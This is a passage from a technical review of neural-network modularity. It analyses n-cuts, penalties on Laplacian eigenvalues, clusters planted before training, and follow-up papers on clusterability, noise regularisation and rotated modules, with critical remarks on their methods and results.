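| P / Q with the loose pair | 0.148 | 0.276 | 0.562 |

Separating the blocks is the better choice for any τ above about 0.3. A very large τ makes the original weights negligible, so every division into two groups has an n-cut near 1.

Zhang and Rohe tested the method on 37 real networks, with τ set to the average degree. They randomly divided each network's edges into two halves, used one half to split the vertices in two, and measured the result on the other half. Plain spectral clustering usually split off a few hundred vertices or fewer. These sets had a lower conductance on the edges used to find them, but some had no internal edges in the other half. The regularized version split off thousands of vertices and ran about eight times as fast, because eigenvectors take longer to compute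 when the small eigenvalues are close together. Adding τ only to the degrees gave exactly the same partitions and kept the matrix sparse.

No study appears to have applied this method to the weight graph of a neural network, though it would be easy to try. Shuffling the weights leaves their total unchanged, so the same τ would suit a trained network and its shuffled copies. Neurons without connections could also stay in the graph.

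But the method works best if the real groups are well separated, which they are not in these classifiers. With 12 groups of equal size and volume and τ equal to the average degree, the regularized n-cut is the mean of the ordinary n-cut and 11. Each additional ordinary group then adds about 0.95 instead of 0.89. A small loose piece with mean degree d adds about τ/(d + τ), which is higher than 0.95 only if d is less than about 5 percent of the average degree. The method would therefore stop the algorithm from splitting off pieces held together by tiny weights, which may be what L2 regularization produces. A pair joined by a strong weight, as in the L1 shuffles, might have half the average degree and add only 0.67. Splitting it off instead of an ordinary group would still lower the n-cut, though by 0.28 rather than 0.89.

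## Training a network to have small eigenvalues

A researcher can train a network to have a good partition instead of searching for one in a finished network. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers a loss, which measures the network's errors. The loss can also include any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. The n-cut of the spectral partition is unsuitable because it jumps whenever k-means moves a neuron to another group, but eigenvalues vary smoothly and need no rounding. Filan and colleagues therefore penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, relying on Cheeger's inequality and its extension to more groups, which link small eigenvalues to a low n-cut.

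### The gradient of an eigenvalue

Let z be an eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian L with length 1, so that its eigenvalue is λ = zᵀLz. A small change in L also changes z, but this has no first-order effect on λ. Since z keeps its length, it can only move in a direction perpendicular to itself, and therefore perpendicular to Lz = λz. What remains is

dλ = zᵀ(dL)z = Σ_ij z_i z_j dL_ij

The derivative of λ with respect to the entry L_ij is therefore z_i z_j, and these derivatives form the outer product zzᵀ. The formula holds only if no other eigenvalue equals λ, since otherwise z would not be unique, but random weights practically never produce exactly equal eigenvalues.

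The next step is to carry this derivative back to the weights. Changing the edge weight A_ij changes the entry of L for that pair and, through the degrees of both neurons, the other entries in their rows and columns. Adding up these effects and writing y_i = z_i/√d_i gives

∂λ/∂A_ij = (y_i − y_j)² − λ(y_i² + y_j²)

An edge weight is the absolute value of a connection, so the derivative changes sign when the connection is negative. In the six-neuron network with equal cross-weights, the formula gives 0.413 for each connection between the channels and −0.041 for each connection within a channel. A training step that lowers λ therefore weakens the connections between the channels and strengthens those within each channel about a tenth as much.

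The derivation in Filan and colleagues' appendix includes only half of a weight's effect on the degrees. Multiplying all weights by the same constant leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so the correct derivatives, each multiplied by its edge weight, must add up to zero. In the six-neuron network they do: 4 × 0.1 × 0.413 − 4 × 1 × 0.041 = 0. With the appendix's version, the derivatives would be 0.320 and −0.134, and the total would be −0.41, as if scaling up all the weights lowered the eigenvalue. If the training code used the printed version, the penalty still pushed these connections in the right direction, but it also wrongly rewarded large weights.

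### Why the weights need a fixed scale

A network can also lower its n-cut without changing what it computes. The ReLU activation function passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, its output is 10 times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the difference.

In a chain of four neurons (one input, two hidden and one output) with no biases and three connections of weight 1, the best division cuts the middle connection and has an n-cut of 0.667. Rescaling only the first hidden neuron by a factor of 10 changes the weights to 10, 0.1 and 1, which lowers the n-cut of the same division to 0.053. The output is still the same for every input, so the lower n-cut does not make the network any easier to separate into parts.

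Penalizing eigenvalues would encourage this kind of rescaling. To prevent it, Filan and colleagues adjust every hidden neuron after each training step so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias has length √2. They rescale the outgoing weights to compensate. Both versions of the chain then have the weights 1.41, 1.41 and 0.5, and an n-cut of 0.919.

This prevents the network from rescaling its neurons, but the resulting n-cut still depends on the length chosen by convention. With a length of 1 instead of √2, the chain's weights would all be 1 and its n-cut would be 0.667 again. Filan and colleagues describe the adjustment only for the penalized networks, so their other n-cuts depend on the scale training gave each neuron. Comparing a network with its shuffled copies does not remove this dependence, because rescaling individual neurons affects the network and the copies differently.

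### Results of the penalty

The experiment used perceptrons with 49 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Filan and colleagues kept the networks small because computing eigenvalues during training was slow. Just before publication, they discovered that a coding problem had caused most of the slowdown. Each row of the table averages ten networks.

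| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruned | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Among pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.60. It also lowered the n-cut of the same networks with their weights shuffled by 1.12, so about 70 percent of the improvement came from the values of the weights and 30 percent from their arrangement. The penalty raised the share of misclassified digits in the pruned networks from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, so Filan and colleagues' claim that it reduces accuracy only slightly is true only before pruning.

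Without pruning, the penalized networks had a higher n-cut than their own shuffles, 8.93 compared with 8.14. If the second, third and fourth eigenvalues were all zero, the network would consist of four separate pieces. Dividing these into twelve groups would add eight groups, each raising the n-cut by about 1, so the n-cut would be about 8. The penalty thus achieved roughly half of the possible reduction from 10.02. The shuffles' n-cut may be lower because shuffling created about three loose pieces, which would fit its size.

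The penalty also acts on the relaxed value, which can fall without improving the best partition, as in the six-neuron network with uneven cross-connections.

### Planting groups before training

Filan and colleagues also tried a method that takes less computation and needs no eigenvalues. Before training, they give each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. They multiply the weights between neurons with different tags by β = 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β) × 9 = 4.6. One pair in ten shares a tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1). This raises the share of the weight between hidden layers that connects neurons with the same tag from 10 percent to about 46 percent. They then train the network as usual. For convolutional networks, they used a milder β of 0.8, which raises this share to only 28 percent.

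| Network and data | Pruned | N-cut, ordinary start | N-cut, planted groups | Shuffles of planted networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | no | 10.024 | 8.718 | 10.065 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | yes | 8.880 | 5.750 | 9.200 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | yes | 8.687 | 6.265 | 9.065 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | no | 10.687 | 10.528 | 10.658 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | yes | 10.462 | 10.148 | 10.001 |
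| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10.377 | 10.357 | 10.034 |

Every perceptron had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and accuracy hardly fell. In pruned MNIST perceptrons, the n-cut fell by 3.13, about twice the drop from the eigenvalue penalty on its smaller networks. The effect was slight in the convolutional networks, and after pruning none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The same was true of the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, pruned or not.

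The perceptrons' low n-cuts come largely from the tags. If we group the hidden neurons by tag, assign the inputs and outputs at random, and split two of the groups to get twelve in total, the n-cut is about 8.9 before training and 8.72 after. Pruning then favours the planted groups because it removes the smallest weights. If we pruned the hidden layers before training and kept the largest 10 percent of the weights, about 87 percent of those would connect neurons with the same tag.

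Training has therefore preserved groups that were chosen at random before it began. This makes the network easier to cut, but nothing in the method gives the groups separate functions. The result is another reason to doubt that a low n-cut is evidence of learned structure, since the network here passes the shuffle test because of its starting weights.

### A partition fixed in advance

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, combined a search with a penalty. They considered only the weights between two neighbouring layers and measured C, the share of the weight that connects neurons in the same cluster. Spectral clustering into two clusters gave C = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. If the k clusters have equal volumes, the n-cut is k(1 − C), which is 0.8 for the spectral clustering and 1 for the random division. Their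 printed algorithm runs k-means separately on the two layers and does not specify how to match the clusters between layers. A poor match would make C too low, especially with many clusters.

They then trained a network for one epoch, divided a layer into four clusters and trained for ten more epochs with the loss

cross-entropy + λ × (a term that rewards a high C)

where cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers and λ, here a chosen constant and not an eigenvalue, was 20. The final networks had C = 0.99, which corresponds to an n-cut of 0.04, compared with 3 for a random division.

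In the 2025 paper, Golechha and colleagues no longer search for a partition. They divide each layer in advance into equal blocks of consecutive neurons and set λ to 40. The hidden neurons of an untrained network are interchangeable, so any assignment is as good as another, and training can fit the weights to it. This avoids the NP-hard problem of finding the best partition. The partition stays fixed while the weights change, and its n-cut can be computed in one pass through the weights. If that n-cut is 0.04, the layer's relaxed value and optimal n-cut must both lie between 0 and 0.04.

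The choice of blocks matters more for a model that has already been trained. Its neurons already have roles, and an arbitrary division may separate neurons that work together. Further training would then have to rebuild connections that a good search would have kept.

The 2025 paper also squares the weights in C, which makes a high score easier to reach. Suppose a layer has four equal clusters, with one weight size inside clusters and another between them. With a squared score of 0.99, the weights between clusters can be 5.8 percent as large as those inside. Because there are three times as many of them, they make up 15 percent of the total absolute weight, and the n-cut is 0.59 instead of the 0.04 that the same score would give without squaring.

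Rescaling can change both versions of C. If a neuron's inputs come from several clusters, shrinking its incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing ones raises C for the layer before it, provided the next layer is not clustered. The 2024 paper describes no adjustment to prevent this. But rescaling cannot change the share of a neuron's incoming weight that comes from its own cluster, so it cannot by itself produce a score of 0.99 in a layer where every neuron has mixed inputs.

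### Smaller circuits, but no more specialization

Golechha and colleagues tested whether the clusters made the networks easier to interpret by pruning each model separately for each class until only the weights needed to recognize that class remained. They call the number of remaining weights the effective circuit size. On CIFAR-10, the circuits of ordinary networks had on average 61 percent more weights than those of clustered ones, ranging from 33 to 90 percent across the ten classes. On MNIST, the ten published differences average 38 percent.

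The circuits in the 2024 paper may be smaller only because training pushes the weights between clusters close to zero. The paper's CIFAR-10 network has about 267,000 weights, and a circuit contains at most about 1 percent of them, or 2,700. The clustered layer has 4,096 weights, of which 3,072 run between clusters. Pruning removes these near-zero weights first, and there are enough of them to account for the whole difference in circuit size, even if the rest of the network is no simpler than before.

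Switching clusters off tests their function more directly. In one comparison by Golechha and colleagues, an ordinary model needed all four modules to answer about 30 percent of samples correctly, while a modular model needed all four for only about 1 percent. This shows that the modules depend less on one another, but they could still all do similar work.

According to the first versions of the research, clusters specialize in particular classes. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues withdraw that claim in a later abstract, reporting that the clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits". The abstract covers convolutional networks, small transformers trained on modular addition, GPT-2 and Pythia trained on Wikipedia text, and Gemma on a chemistry data set. The revision appeared on 25 July 2025, and Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper a day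 later. The models did not specialize more even though their weights were partitioned almost perfectly, so a failure to find a good partition cannot explain the result.

### Noise that keeps channels apart

The December 2025 paper *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* obtains modules without choosing a partition or penalizing eigenvalues. Its networks have four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the task requires each output to be a separate nonlinear function of one input. A modular solution has four channels, with four eigenvalues near zero and the rest near one.

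During training, each neuron receives random noise whose variance is proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity. With α = 0, all neurons get equally strong noise and no modules appear. With α = 1 or α = 2, the four eigenvalues drop towards zero. Setting α = 1 makes the variance grow with activity as it does in the firing of many biological neurons.

The paper explains the difference by calculating how much the noise adds to the expected squared error. In a network with one hidden layer, the added error is the sum over all outgoing weights w of w² × |h|^α, multiplied by a constant. For α = 0 it reduces to the L2 penalty, which doesn't change when the space of hidden activities is rotated, so a network can mix its channels without increasing the penalty. When α is above zero, the sum depends on how active each neuron is, and mixing can increase it.

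Noise alone does not make a network modular. Linear networks stayed mixed even with α = 2, and networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, which level off for large inputs, became less modular than those with ReLU. Dropout acts like noise with α = 2 and also produced modules. This may help explain why dropout increased the advantage of perceptrons over their shuffles in the experiments by Filan and colleagues, although they used a much higher dropout rate (0.5 instead of 0.05) and tasks without known channels.

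The training never targets the eigenvalues, so four small ones are stronger evidence of separate channels here than in a network trained to have them. The number of small eigenvalues in each layer also fits the task. When two of the inputs had to be combined before the nonlinear functions, the first layer had three small eigenvalues and the later layers had four. When the combination came last, the first three layers each had four small eigenvalues, and only the final layer mixed the channels.

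However, these eigenvalues come from the graph that links neurons with similar inputs, not from the weight graph. Before comparing neurons, the paper scales each one's incoming weights to length 1, so the similarities do not depend on their overall size. If the channels were completely separate, the weight graph would also have at least four zero eigenvalues, but the two graphs' eigenvalues can differ when the channels are only partly separate.

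The method finds modules only if the task has them and there is enough data. The number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. For an image classifier, we don't know what those functions are, if any, so finding no modules could mean that the task has none or that there was too little data.

### Modules in rotated directions

Rotating a network's hidden space can make it impossible to find perfectly separate channels by partitioning neurons. For example, in a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, each input might connect to its own output through its own hidden neuron, with every connection having weight 1. Dividing the network into these two channels gives an n-cut of 0. If the hidden space is rotated by 45 degrees and the next layer undoes the rotation, the network computes the same function, but all eight possible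 connections have an absolute weight of 0.707. The best n-cut into two groups is then 1, as high as for a random division.

With ReLU, this rotation would change the function, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. The tanh function is nearly linear for small inputs, so rotating a tanh network's activities may barely change the function.

The results of Saha and colleagues (October 2026) fit this difference. Their tanh networks showed separate modules only after a rotation or a more general linear map. In networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74 percent of the neurons specialized in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 percent in the tanh networks. Sorting the softplus neurons by specialization gave a separation score of 0.59. Rotation raised the score to 0.73, so even in these networks some of the structure was in combinations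 of neurons rather than in individual ones.

The more general linear map scored 0.70 on the softplus networks, slightly below the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. Either the search missed a better map, or it was hindered by its training objective, which rewards a good readout of each task rather than a high separation score.

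Constraining the signs of the weights can also tie modules to neurons. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* requires all outgoing recurrent weights of a neuron to have the same sign, and the constrained networks scored higher on a measure of modularity than unconstrained ones. A rotation would usually break this constraint by mixing positive and negative weights.

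Saha and colleagues also looked for separate directions in pretrained models. They separated content from style in vision models and syntax from semantics in language models, although the same neurons contributed to both functions in each pair. For these models, they describe checking whether similar inputs lie close together in each set of directions. This is weaker evidence than disabling one function while another survives.

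The n-cut can't simply be extended to rotated directions. For any matrix of weights between two hidden layers, the singular value decomposition gives a rotation of each layer after which every direction in one layer connects to at most one direction in the next. In those coordinates, even random weights split into separate pairs with an n-cut of 0, so a search over rotations needs information beyond the weights. Saha and colleagues specify two functions in advance and train the rotation to separate them. Their method can therefore confirm a suspected division, but it can't produce a list of modules from the weights alone.
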